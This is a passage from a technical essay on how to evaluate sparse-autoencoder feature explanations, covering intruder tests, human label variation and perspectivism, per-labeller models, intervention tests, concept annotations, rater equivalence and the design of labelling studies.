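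The decline was smaller for the SAE features that Paulo and Belrose tested. Accuracy was up to 20 points lower on the weakest activations than on the strongest, but it stayed well above chance. For the most interpretable features, it remained above 75% at every activation strength.

Weak activations may be harder because the pattern is fainter or because another meaning appears. Suppose that a feature responds strongly to Socrates, but at lower strengths responds equally often to Socrates and Los Angeles. A reader who does not know the feature may see three texts about Socrates, one about Los Angeles and an intruder about tea, and have to guess which of the last two is the intruder. With four randomly drawn weakly activating texts, this split happens half the time, so even a reader who makes no other mistakes would be right only 75% of the time, although both topics are easy to recognise.

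Zimmermann and colleagues considered a similar objection. They found that activations tapered off smoothly, without separate peaks that might indicate different kinds of behaviour. But two meanings with overlapping ranges of activation can also produce one smooth curve, so the finding weakens the objection without ruling it out.

Paulo and Belrose also tested whether a feature's meaning changes with activation strength. In this version, all five texts activate the feature, but four come from one tenth of the feature's activation range and the fifth comes from another. When four texts came from the top tenth and one from the bottom, the language model Llama 3.1 70B found the odd one out 51% of the time. When four came from the bottom tenth and one from the top, it was right only about 13% of the time, below the 20% expected from guessing. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most features cannot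 be both monosemantic and simply on or off.

The 13% also illustrates why known answers matter. Without them, a model that starts from the majority vote would tend to treat a widely shared wrong answer as correct and the item as easy. With an answer key, researchers can see that the item misleads people or models.

### Why free descriptions have no difficulty score

To estimate difficulty, researchers have to count how often people are right, so someone must first decide which free descriptions are correct. If one person writes "courts of law" and another writes "the word *court*", the feature will seem harder if a judge accepts only the first than if the judge accepts both. Free descriptions also have no fixed list of possible answers, so researchers can't calculate how often guessing would succeed.

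Researchers can avoid this problem by asking people to use their descriptions of a feature to predict which new texts will activate it, as the C²R study did. The activations show which predictions are right, so a Rasch model could estimate each feature's difficulty if enough people made predictions about the same features and texts.

The new texts must include some for which the descriptions lead to different predictions, such as the passage about candidates who court young voters. If both people predict equally well on ordinary passages but only one succeeds on these, the difference comes from what they think the feature means, and a single difficulty score for the feature would not show this.

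## When should different readings be kept apart instead of merged?

Latent-class models and models of item difficulty both produce one label per item. But when people apply a concept in different, equally defensible ways, a merged label may match nobody's concept. Researchers then learn more by scoring a feature against each reading separately. *Perspectivism* is the view that differing labels can all be valid, and that researchers should keep them in the data and in the evaluation. It was developed for language tasks such as judging whether a comment is offensive, and only part of it applies to features.

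### Weak and strong perspectivism

In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) argued against seven "myths" of data labelling, including the beliefs that every item has one correct interpretation and that disagreement is a sign of bad work. They had crowdworkers choose which medical relation a sentence expresses between two highlighted terms. Everyone chose "treats" for a sentence that calls antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus. Workers split over a sentence about using the insecticide DDT against typhus-carrying insects when antibiotics were scarce. A reader can infer that antibiotics treat typhus, but the sentence never states this. Aroyo and Welty took the split as evidence that the sentence is an unclear example of the relation and should therefore count for less when researchers train or test a system.

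In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) introduced the term "human label variation" for differences between plausible labels, excluding those caused by slips of attention. Plank prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the labels cannot all be right. Plank still accepts a single label for questions on which people largely agree, such as whether an image contains a bird.

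*Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Cabitza, Campagner and Basile, 2023) distinguishes weak from strong perspectivism. Weak perspectivists collect labels from many people and combine them into one label per item, while strong perspectivists keep the labels separate throughout training and evaluation. The Dawid-Skene model fits the weak definition, and Sirotkina (2026) classifies it that way in *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder*. Sirotkina recommends the weak form for factual questions and the strong form for evaluative ones, such as whether a text is toxic.

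A majority label can represent individual labellers poorly, even when they are experts. Cabitza and colleagues describe a study in which 13 radiologists diagnosed 427 images, and no radiologist agreed with the majority on more than 89% of them. In a study of emotion recognition, the average rater matched the majority less than half the time.

### Can opinion settle what a feature detects?

A feature's activation on a passage is a number that anyone with access to the model can compute, and it doesn't depend on whether labellers agree. If fifty people label a feature "politeness" but it responds only to the word "please", all fifty are wrong, and they could find this out by testing the feature on a rude sentence containing "please". Aroyo and Welty's claim that truth is "entirely relative" outside mathematics, and depends mainly on whether people agree, therefore cannot be right about activations.

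However, an explanation links the activations to a human concept, and only the activations are fixed. To test the claim that a feature responds to toxic comments, researchers have to know which comments are toxic, and people differ about that. Let $a$ be the feature's activations on a set of comments and $c^{(r)}$ the labels that follow from reading $r$ of "toxic". The explanation then has a separate score for each reading:

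$$\rho_r = \mathrm{corr}\big(a,\, c^{(r)}\big)$$

People can check each score whether or not they share the reading behind it. But the word "toxic" does not determine which score to report. A feature could match one group's use of the word closely and another's poorly, and merging the labels would hide the difference.

This gives labellers authority over which comments they would call toxic, but not over whether a feature responds to those comments. The case for perspectivism is therefore strongest for marking tasks, in which people decide whether a concept is present. When people instead describe a feature in their own words, conflicting descriptions usually predict different activations, and researchers can test those predictions on new inputs.

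### Scoring the "court" feature

The "court" feature is active on the law and tennis passages alike, but only the two wide readers mark the tennis ones. Its correlation with the labels was 0.71 under the narrow reading and 1.00 under the wide one. Averaging everyone's labels gives a third figure:

| Labels used | Law (8) | Tennis (4) | Other (12) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow reading | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
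| Wide reading | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Average of all four people | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.93 |

Merging the labels gives a correlation of 0.93, which neither reading of "court" gives on its own. The midpoint of the two readings' correlations is only 0.85. A researcher who saw only the merged figure might conclude that "court" is a good explanation with a rare exception, because the correlation would have been almost the same, 0.92, if everyone had agreed and a single activating passage had lacked the concept.

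The merged figure also depends on how many of the four are wide readers. For the same feature and passages, it would be 0.83 with one wide reader and 0.98 with three.

The split in this example came from a vague instruction, so two clearer questions would solve the problem without perspectivist methods. Researchers could ask labellers whether the passage contains the word "court" and, separately, whether it mentions a court of law. Ordinary merging within each question would then give 1.00 and 0.71.

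Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!*, separate such unclear tasks, and inputs that lack necessary context, from what they call *polyphonic* inputs, which people judge differently even though the meaning is clear. For example, everyone understands "I hate boomers", but people disagree about whether boomers can be targets of hate speech. Khurana and colleagues examined the experiments in 64 papers and concluded that researchers had neglected the difference between ambiguous and polyphonic inputs. The difference matters for features because a clearer question can resolve disagreement about "court" but not about "toxic", unless the researchers impose a definition. They may do so, as in any prescriptive task, but their claim then holds only for "toxic" as they define it.

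### Soft labels

A *soft label* records the share of people who gave each answer, such as 50% "yes" and 50% "no" for a tennis passage. Researchers can train a system to predict these shares, and often score it by cross-entropy,

$$H(p,q) = -\sum_k p_k \log q_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of people who chose label $k$ and $q_k$ is the predicted share. For any given item, the score is lowest when the prediction is exactly right, but that lowest value is zero only if everyone agreed. With natural logarithms, a perfect prediction for an evenly divided item scores 0.69. A prediction of 90% "yes" for an item on which everyone said "yes" scores 0.11, which looks better although the prediction is worse. The Manhattan distance, $\sum_k |p_k - q_k|$, avoids this problem because every perfect prediction scores zero.

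Vote shares can be easier to learn than majority labels. In *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse*, Pastor and Oostdijk (2026) studied tweets that make an argument but leave a premise or the conclusion unstated. Five people judged each of 1,482 tweets. The systems the researchers trained could not get much beyond 0.67 on F1, a score that penalises both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, however much data or extra information they were given. The researchers then built a model that predicts how the five votes will split, separately estimating which way readers lean and how divided they are likely to be. It captured the disagreement better without lowering F1.

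A soft label records how many people gave each answer but not which people gave it. The tennis passages would have the same soft labels if all four people had guessed and happened to split evenly each time. The 0.93 in the table is a correlation with soft labels, so a researcher can keep every vote share and still lose the distinction between the two readings.

### Modelling each labeller

To keep the readings, researchers have to know which labels came from the same person. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, trained a language model to predict each labeller's answers separately. The model turns text $i$ into a list of numbers $h_i$ that serves for everyone, and a small output layer, or head, for each person $j$ turns that list into a prediction:

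$$P(y_{ij}) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_j h_i + b_j)$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is person $j$'s label, and $W_j$ and $b_j$ are values learned for that person alone. The softmax function turns the results into probabilities. Training uses whatever labels exist, so nobody has to label every text.

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues tested this on hate speech, with 18 labellers, and on six emotions, with 82. On all seven tasks, the combined vote of the heads predicted the majority label at least as well as a model trained on majority labels. Disagreement among the heads also tracked disagreement among people better than standard measures of model uncertainty did.

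Majority labels can contradict each other when different people judge similar items. If most labellers of one tennis passage read "court" narrowly and most labellers of another read it broadly, the majority will mark "court" absent from the first and present in the second. The merged labels then look like noise, even though each person was consistent.

Giving each labeller a separate head takes a lot of computation and is often unnecessary. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) describes grouping labellers who tend to agree and modelling each group. This outperformed both majority voting and separate models for each labeller, and took less computation than the separate models. For "court", two groups would be enough.

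In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) let the user of a classifier choose whose judgement it follows. The user specifies a jury, for example six women and six men with certain backgrounds. The system repeatedly draws matching people from the original labellers, predicts how each would judge a new comment, and combines the predictions into a verdict. It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict.

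Eighteen moderators of online communities designed juries to judge toxic comments, and their choices changed 14% of the classifications. The system's predictions for individual jurors had an average error of 0.62, compared with 1.05 for a standard classifier that gives one answer for everybody. Gordon and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a toxicity classifier's AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.73 when the evaluation properly accounted for minority labels. AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random toxic comment above a random non-toxic one, so 0.5 is chance.

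A jury still merges its members' votes, but the user chooses the members openly. Researchers who report that a feature detects toxicity could likewise state whose use of the word they tested the feature against.

### The Learning With Disagreements shared tasks

The Learning With Disagreements competitions have compared such methods on common data since 2021. The first two editions scored predictions of soft labels by cross-entropy. The third, which fifteen teams entered, replaced cross-entropy with distance measures and added a second task, predicting each named labeller's answers (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025, *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*).

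The table shows the lowest error on this second task for each dataset, next to the error from always predicting the most frequent label. For irony and NLI, both numbers are error rates. For the other two datasets, they are the average distance between predicted and actual ratings, as a share of the rating scale.

| Dataset | Labellers | Lowest error | Most frequent label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irony, nine languages | 506 | 0.289 | 0.316 |
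| Sarcasm | 872 | 0.156 | 0.239 |
| Paraphrases | 4 | 0.080 | 0.362 |
| NLI (VariErr) | 4 | 0.124 | 0.345 |

Systems could predict each person's labels very well in the two datasets where the same four people had labelled all 500 items. Those people had also written reasons for their labels, and the leading systems used these reasons. Prediction is easier if a system sees the reason for the label it has to predict.

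On irony, the best system barely improved on the most-frequent-label baseline. Leonardelli and colleagues suggest that the large number of labellers was the cause, but the mixture of languages, or irony itself, may be a better explanation. The sarcasm data had more labellers and fewer labels from each (about 37, compared with 186 for irony), yet the best system there reduced the error by a third. The two error measures are not strictly comparable, though.

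The top three systems overall first predicted each labeller's answers and then added them up to get soft labels, so modelling people separately also helped to predict how a group would divide. But every labeller in the test had appeared in the training data, so a feature study that recruits new crowdworkers each time might not do as well.

### Contested concepts, different expertise and plain error

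"Toxic" and "polite" are contested concepts. Two people can understand a comment equally well, know the same facts and still disagree about whether it is polite. Collecting more labels would show how common each view is, but it wouldn't make either one correct. If a claim uses such a word in its everyday sense, researchers should report a score for each substantial group of readers.

People with different expertise may be answering different questions. Aroyo and Welty gave medical experts and crowdworkers a sentence that says a physician identified "the relationship" between haemophilia and a joint disease. The experts knew that haemophilia causes the disease, and marked it as the cause. The crowd marked no relation, because the sentence doesn't say what the relationship is. Across all the relations, the crowd was about as accurate as the experts (0.81 and 0.79), and its literal reading was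 more useful for training a system to extract what texts state.

When labellers disagree about a feature because one has more expertise, testing the feature on new inputs can often settle the disagreement. Suppose a feature activates on code that builds database queries unsafely. A layperson may label it "database code" and a programmer "code open to injection attacks". If the feature stays inactive on safe database code, the programmer is right. The layperson's label is understandable, but researchers have no reason to keep it as a second reading of the feature.

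Plain errors don't belong in the evaluation, and repeat labelling and reviews of written reasons can help find them. A dataset can contain both errors and real variation. Xu, Santosh T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, cite an analysis of two datasets in which people compared responses from language models. Labellers disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and pure error explained fewer than a quarter of those cases. Keeping every label would therefore have preserved many mistakes, though the disagreements hidden by merging them would mostly have been real differences.

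### The costs of keeping labels apart

Keeping readings separate requires more labels per item. Cabitza and colleagues suggest at least 12 people per item for yes/no questions, so that a clear majority can be statistically significant. If both answers were equally likely, 12 people would split 10–2 or more unevenly about 4% of the time. Five people would all agree about 6% of the time, so even a unanimous panel of five misses the usual 5% threshold. Aroyo and Welty found that the distribution of answers stabilised at about 15 workers per sentence.

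Oikarinen and colleagues spent $2,160 on their 2026 comparison of neuron explanations, which used three workers per image. Fifteen workers per image would cost $10,800 at the same rate. Scoring an explanation separately for each person would also require each person to judge many of the images, but their workers saw only 15 at a time.

Researchers may also excuse poor labelling as a difference in perspective. The crowdworkers in that study agreed much less about plain concepts than three of the authors did, and different views of what a lizard is probably don't explain the gap. Sirotkina warns that strong perspectivism can model noise as perspective when the question is factual. Cabitza and colleagues list separating subjectivity from error as an open problem.

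Aroyo and Welty flag only workers who regularly disagree with the crowd and do not generally agree with any other worker. They first leave out the least clear sentences, so that workers aren't penalized for being given a batch of unclear ones. This rule would not flag someone who reads "court" broadly, because another worker agrees with them, but it would probably flag someone who marks passages about cooking. It would also fail to flag two people who share the same misunderstanding, so researchers still have to examine workers' reasons for their labels.

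Grouping people by age, gender or nationality may do little to reduce the number of labels needed. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) added layers for such groups to a model that predicts each person's toxicity labels, but the predictions did not improve significantly. The fallacy in the title is the assumption that a group's average behaviour explains what its individual members do. In the 2025 competition, demographic information made a negligible difference to the winning system, though a smaller model benefited from information about nationality and ethnicity.

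How people have labelled other items is usually a better guide to how they will label a new one than the group they belong to. For example, Gordon and colleagues' system lets users choose jurors by group but predicts each juror's label individually.

### When variation between people is the subject

*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses SAE features to study what people like. The data are pairs of responses, mostly from language models, each labelled with the one somebody preferred. The researchers train an SAE on the difference between the two responses' embeddings (lists of numbers that represent their content), so each feature stands for a way responses can differ, such as using paragraphs instead of bulleted lists. A language model describes the features, and the researchers keep only the descriptions that predict activations significantly better than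 chance.

One dataset identified the labellers, so Movva and colleagues could estimate how strongly each feature sways each person:

$$P(\text{first response preferred}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_{j,a}\, z_j + \gamma\,\ell), \qquad \beta_{j,a} \sim \mathcal{N}(\beta_j, \tau_j^2)$$

Here $z_j$ is the activation of feature $j$, $\ell$ is the difference in length, and $\beta_{j,a}$ is the feature's effect on person $a$. This effect averages $\beta_j$ across people, and $\tau_j$ measures how much it varies between them. The constants $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are the same for everyone.

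People differed most about paragraphs and lists. They generally preferred lists (the average effect of paragraphs was −0.37), but the spread was 0.42, and an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. No other feature had a spread above 0.22. Direct, practical suggestions had that spread and an average effect of 0.39, so under the model's bell curve only about 4% of people would dislike them. People can therefore differ in how strongly they feel about a feature even when nearly all of them prefer the same thing.

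The preference for paragraphs also varied with age, education and gender. Movva and colleagues nevertheless adjusted their model to individuals, using up to 16 conversations from each person. Adjusting the effect of this one feature raised AUC on those people's other choices by up to 1.1%.

These labellers disagree about whether a feature is desirable, not about what it detects. We can keep their choices separate to see who likes paragraphs, but whether "uses paragraphs instead of lists" accurately describes the feature still depends on its activations, not on anyone's opinion.

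Movva and colleagues merged opinions when they checked whether their descriptions were clear. Three outside researchers rated 47 features as interpretable or not, and were told to answer "no" if spotting the concept in a response "would often be subjective". All 47 passed by the median rating, which for three yes/no answers is the majority vote. Every feature could therefore have received one "no", for a total of 47 out of 141 answers, and still passed.

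## What reference data does each kind of claim need?

Human labels can settle only some kinds of claim about features. They can show that a passage mentions a court of law, but not that switching off a feature would change what the model writes.

| Claim | Reference data | Evidence against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| It activates on concept C | Concept labels on inputs with strong, weak and zero activations, and new texts that contain C | It activates without C, or stays inactive when C is present |
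| It has one meaning | Several descriptions of the feature, tested on new inputs | Two unrelated descriptions each predict activations |
| People can understand it | People's success at predicting its activations | People do no better than on a random direction |
| The model uses it | Experiments that change the activation inside the model | The output hardly changes |

### "It activates on concept C"

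If a feature represents a concept C, it should be active when C is present and inactive when C is absent. Labels on the strongest activations test only whether C is present when the feature is highly active. Researchers also need labels on weakly activating inputs, where a second meaning may appear, and on inputs with zero activation, where the feature may be missing cases of C.

Researchers can find useful inputs with zero activation by importance sampling, or by writing new texts and checking whether the feature activates. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) uses new texts to measure a feature's *sensitivity*, the probability that it activates on texts similar to those that already activate it.

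For each feature, they gave the language model GPT-4.1-mini 15 short activating texts, asked it for ten new ones of the same kind, and counted how many of the new texts activated the feature. They gave it no description of the feature. In early trials, adding an automated description made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some descriptions were too general.

Tian and colleagues applied this to an SAE with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Of the features they tested, 1,347 scored at least 0.9 on a standard automated test of interpretability. Of these, 82 activated on no more than half of their ten new texts, and 23 on no more than a fifth. Chance could explain some of the 82, because a feature that activates on 70% of such texts would activate on five or fewer out of ten about 15% of the time, though it would almost never activate on two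 or fewer.

The new texts might also have been poor imitations. To check, annotators compared each text with a feature's activating examples without knowing its source. They called 79% of the 62 generated texts that failed to activate their feature "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of 24 texts that did activate it. They rated all 16 texts written for other features as unrelated or only weakly related. The failures therefore seem to come from the features.

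Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. Tian and colleagues tested only features that were active at least 15 times in 2 million tokens and usually stayed active when the text was shortened, so these averages leave out 79% of the features sampled from the largest SAE. One known cause of low sensitivity is *feature absorption*, in which a general feature, such as one for mathematics, stays inactive because a more specific one, such as one for algebra, activates instead.

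Sensitivity measures whether a feature responds to new texts that resemble its old examples. A claim that the feature represents a named concept also needs a second set of texts, written from the name alone. If a feature labelled "harmful requests" responds to texts that resemble its examples but not to other harmful requests, the label is too broad. If it misses many texts in both sets, the feature itself is unreliable. People still have to confirm that the second set contains the concept, and a contested concept such as "toxic" needs a separate set for each interpretation.

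### "It has one meaning"

A single description can't support this claim, as the Socrates example showed. Researchers need several independent descriptions and new inputs that distinguish between them, which the cluster-and-relabel test provides.

Giving each labeller a different sample of inputs makes a feature's second meaning easier to find. Suppose that 10% of the feature's activating inputs have a second meaning, and that a labeller notices it only after seeing at least two of them. A random sample of 20 activating inputs has about a 61% chance of including two or more. If three labellers share one sample, the chance that at least one of them can notice the second meaning is still about 61%. With three separate samples, it rises to about 94%.

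If two people label separate samples, they may disagree only because they saw different inputs. Researchers should therefore show everyone the same inputs when studying disagreement, but vary the inputs when searching for extra meanings. Even a thorough search cannot rule out a second meaning, so researchers should report how many inputs and collections of text they searched.

### "People can understand it"

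A claim that people can interpret a feature needs evidence of how people perform on tasks involving it. Asking them whether the feature is interpretable collects opinions, whereas intruder tasks and predictions about new texts measure whether they have learned something about it. The same people should also attempt these tasks on random directions, the control used in the BERT experiment.

The claim also depends on which people took part. Machine learning researchers may recognise a pattern in computer code that most crowdworkers would miss, so evidence that one group can understand a feature does not show that the other can.

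Automated scores can be too high or too low. Ye and colleagues found that they can be high for untrained networks. Tian and colleagues inspected features with high sensitivity but low automated scores, and most looked interpretable. They attributed the low scores to noise in the automated test.

### "The model uses it"

A feature's activation is a number computed partway through the model, and later layers may not use it. Labellers can't tell whether the model uses the feature by reading the inputs that activate it, because those inputs would look the same either way. To find out, researchers have to *intervene*, which means changing the activation while the model runs and observing the output.

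*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) tested SAE features in this way on a task that earlier researchers had studied in detail. The language model GPT-2 Small reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" and should continue with "Mary". Three attributes describe each sentence: the name that should come next, the repeated name, and which of the two appears first.

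Because they knew these attributes, Makelov and colleagues could build a *supervised feature dictionary*, a set of directions calculated from labelled examples. The direction for "Mary" as the next name is

$$u_{\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[a \mid \text{next name is Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[a]$$

where $a$ is the activation of one part of the model and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over sentences. Adding the three relevant directions to the overall average gives an approximation of the activation for any sentence. The researchers then used three tests, first on this dictionary and then on SAEs:

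- **Sufficiency:** Replace the real activations with the approximation. The model should still prefer "Mary" to "John".
- **Necessity:** Remove the approximation, leaving the overall average and whatever the dictionary failed to capture. The preference should collapse.
- **Control:** Swap one attribute for another, such as "Mary" for "Mike". The model should predict the same next word as it does when it receives the real activation from a sentence about Mike.

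SAEs of the original design did well on sufficiency and necessity when trained on sentences from the task, but not when trained on general web text. They were much worse than the supervised dictionary at control. Two newer designs, gated and TopK SAEs, came close to the supervised dictionary.

A successful swap can still be misleading. If an SAE had one feature for every combination of the three attributes, swapping a single feature would replace all the information the activation held about the sentence. Makelov and colleagues therefore also measured how much of the activation each edit removed. They changed whole groups of attention heads that play the same role, because this has a stronger effect than changing one head, so a weak effect from one unit is poor evidence that the model doesn't use the information.

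The newer SAEs came closest to the supervised dictionary when the researchers chose the features that moved the activation nearest to its target, and did less well when features were chosen by how closely they matched an attribute's name. A feature can therefore be useful for controlling the model without having the best label, so the claim "the model uses its feature for Mary" needs evidence for both the feature's label and its effect on the model.

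### Existing concept annotations

Researchers can avoid collecting new ratings if somebody has already labelled the inputs. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, used bird photographs labelled with 312 attributes, such as the colour and pattern of each body part, and everyday scenes labelled with the objects in them. They trained SAEs on the outputs of two image models and searched for the features that best matched each label.

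One attribute may be spread over several features, so their method can combine up to three, counting the attribute as detected if any of them is active. This works for an attribute that is divided into cases, such as stripes on small birds and stripes on large ones, but not for the paper's own example, in which one feature detects stripes and another detects bellies, because a plain belly would count as a striped one.

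A match can arise because two things tend to occur together. To test for this, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute, such as a bird with a solid breast and the same bird with a spotted one. Their score is

$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

where $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is the average change in whether the features matched to the added attribute are on, and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is the same for the attribute removed. If the features always switched on and off correctly, the score would be 2. Unrelated features should score about zero.

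The score fell almost to zero for an untrained SAE and for random activations, as it should. An existing measure of monosemanticity hardly changed, although Klotz and colleagues note that its designers did not intend it for judging whole SAEs. The image pairs also revealed failures that the annotations alone missed. For TopK SAEs trained on the birds, the match with the annotations improved as the number of features grew to 2,048, but the score on edited images peaked early and then fell sharply.

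Klotz and colleagues describe their results in causal terms, but these experiments change the image, not the activation. They can therefore show that spots on a bird make a feature activate, but not that the image model uses the feature for anything.

Annotations also cover only the concepts that somebody chose to label. With 312 attributes and at most three features for each, the method can match at most 936 features, so most of a 4,096-feature SAE would go unexamined. An unmatched feature may be meaningless or may detect something that nobody annotated. Klotz and colleagues acknowledge that the quality and detail of the annotations limit the method. Any disagreement among the original annotators also carries over into the matches, but it isn't visible in a dataset with one final label per image.

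### Models with known internals

A supervised dictionary depends on researchers choosing the right attributes. Makelov and colleagues took theirs from earlier work on the same task, but they call the choice of attributes a central limitation. Their sentences also follow fixed templates, and every new task needs its own analysis. The dictionary is a useful standard for features connected with names in these sentences, but it provides no information about the rest of the SAE.

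Researchers can also test an interpretability method on a model whose workings are known because somebody designed them. *Tracr* (2023) describes a tool that converts a human-readable program into a transformer that carries it out, so researchers can check whether a method recovers the program. But *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) warns that findings from such models may not generalise to transformers trained in the usual way.

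Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) explain in *InterpBench* that Tracr models are unrealistic because most of their weights and activations are zero and none of their features are in superposition. They therefore trained 86 more realistic transformers to follow known algorithms, nearly all taken from Tracr programs.

Their training method runs the network on one input while replacing some of its activations with those from another input. The researchers make the corresponding swap in the known algorithm and train the network to match the algorithm's answer. Because other parts of the network could still contribute to the answer, the method also swaps the activations of parts that should play no role and penalises the network if the output changes. In the 16 main models, the outputs passed both kinds of check every time on the validation data.

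These models are good for testing methods that look for the parts of a network responsible for a task. Gupta and colleagues used them to find a difference (p ≈ 0.0004) between two such methods that had performed similarly in an earlier comparison. The models are much less useful for testing feature labels. Each one performs only one task and has too few features to show superposition, so the researchers did not use them to test SAEs. They also say the benchmark is unsuitable for judging descriptions in ordinary language.

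### Training the same SAE again

Training an SAE several times can test whether it finds consistent features, without labels or a known algorithm. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) train the same kind of SAE from different random starting points. They pair the features from two runs to match their directions as closely as possible, then average the similarity of the pairs, where 1 means identical directions. TopK SAEs trained on language models reached about 0.80, while earlier work had found that as few as 30% of features overlapped between runs.

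A feature that appears in only one run is a weak candidate for "the model's feature for courts". But agreement between runs, like agreement between people, can differ from accuracy. In artificial data with 80 known features, SAEs with room for 160 recovered the known ones with a similarity of 0.95, but their similarity to each other was only 0.77 because different runs used the spare features differently. Conversely, Song and colleagues warn that highly consistent features can still have plausible but false explanations.

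### Is human judgement the gold standard?

Klotz and colleagues call human evaluation the gold standard for interpretability and treat existing annotations as a practical substitute. They are right about human evaluation when the claim is that people can understand a feature, because what people manage to do is the final test of that claim. They are only partly right when the claim is that the feature activates on C, because people decide only which inputs count as C. Human judgement is the wrong kind of evidence for the claim that the model uses the feature.

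The standard also depends on who supplies the labels, as the gap between authors and crowdworkers in the study by Oikarinen and colleagues showed.

*Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes questions with an objective answer from those on which people can validly differ. For the first kind, it recommends using the objective answer directly if it is available, as researchers can with activations. For the second, it recommends comparing an automatic judge with one person at a time and averaging the scores, instead of comparing it with the majority vote.

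Suppose 60% of people would call each comment in a collection toxic, and an automatic judge calls all of them toxic. The judge agrees with a randomly chosen person 60% of the time. It agrees with the majority of three people about 65% of the time, and with the majority of a very large panel almost always. The majority vote makes the judge look better because it removes the 40% who disagree.

Even when items have right answers, mistakes in human labels can also hide an automatic judge's errors. If people are wrong on 10% of items, a perfect judge will match their labels 90% of the time. A judge that is right only 80% of the time can match them just as often if it repeats every human mistake and makes as many of its own on other items. Researchers who validate an automatic judge against people therefore need some items with known answers, such as predictions about activations.

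### Rater equivalence

A score of 80% agreement with people means little without knowing how well people predict one another. *Rater equivalence*, which Resnick and colleagues introduced, is the number of people whose combined label does as well as the automatic judge. If ten people have labelled the same features, researchers can calculate it as follows:

1. Set one person's labels aside as the evaluation labels.
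2. Draw $k$ of the other nine people and combine their labels into one prediction per feature.
3. Score this prediction, and the automatic judge's, against the person set aside.
4. Repeat with many different draws and with $k$ from 1 to 9, and average the scores for each $k$.

The averages form a *power curve*, $p(k)$, which usually rises as the panel grows. If the judge's average score is $s$, its rater equivalence is

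$$k^* = \min\{k : p(k) \ge s\}$$

with straight lines filling the gaps between whole numbers. In one example from Resnick and colleagues, a judge has a rater equivalence of 1.96. It does as well as a panel with two people for 96% of the items and one person for the rest.

Unlike Kohli's effective panel size, which describes a group of models, rater equivalence compares a single judge with people.

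The result depends on how the researchers combine the people's labels. A poor method makes the panels look weak and the judge look strong. Resnick and colleagues provide a method that learns from the whole dataset how to turn a set of votes into probabilities, and they prove it is the best choice when the score is cross-entropy. The estimated number of people also tends to be too high when there are few items. The power curve flattens as panels grow, so a small error in the score can add several people to the estimate.

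High rater equivalence means that a judge predicts people's labels well, even if those labels are wrong. In the "court" example, suppose that half of a large population reads the word narrowly and half reads it widely. A judge could predict "yes" with 100% probability for law passages, 50% for tennis and 0% for the rest. No finite panel would quite match it on cross-entropy, so its rater equivalence would be infinite, even though its predictions would not settle what "court" means.

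### A crossed study

Estimating rater equivalence requires several labels for each feature, and so does measuring disagreement. In a crossed study, where everyone rates every feature, researchers can separate three sources of variation, using the model

$$x_{ij} = \mu + f_i + r_j + e_{ij}$$

where $x_{ij}$ is person $j$'s rating of feature $i$ and $\mu$ is the overall average. The term $f_i$ is how much higher or lower people in general rate that feature, and $r_j$ is how lenient or strict the person is. Everything else goes into $e_{ij}$. *Validated Intraclass Correlation Statistics to Test Item Performance Models* (2010) uses the same kind of model for measures such as response times.

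Let $F$, $R$ and $E$ be the variances of the three terms. With $n$ features and $m$ labellers, the study averages over $n$ values of $f$, $m$ values of $r$ and $nm$ values of $e$, so the variance of the mean rating is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{x}) = \frac{F}{n} + \frac{R}{m} + \frac{E}{nm}$$

The standard error is the square root of this variance. Rating more features does not reduce $R/m$, so a study whose only labeller is strict will still give a low average.

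Suppose the ratings are 0 for "no" and 1 for "yes", with invented values $F = 0.04$, $R = 0.02$ and $E = 0.06$. These would fit a study where about 86% of answers are "yes". Two people would disagree on $2(R+E) = 16\%$ of the features, and Krippendorff's alpha would be about 0.33. The table compares four ways to spend 240 ratings. Its last column gives the share of the variance in features' scores that comes from real differences between features, which matters if researchers want to pick out the best features.

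| Features | Labellers | Standard error of the mean | Reliability of each feature's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| 60 | 4 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 24 | 10 | 0.06 | 0.87 |
| 240 | 10, each rating a different 24 | 0.05 | 0.33 |

Among the crossed designs, the standard error is lowest with about $\sqrt{240R/F} \approx 11$ labellers. But the uncrossed design in the last row gives an even more precise estimate of the mean. Researchers who only want to know what share of features people call interpretable should therefore use many labellers and give each one different features. They need a crossed study to learn which features people disagree about, because with one rating per feature they can't separate $F$ from $E$.

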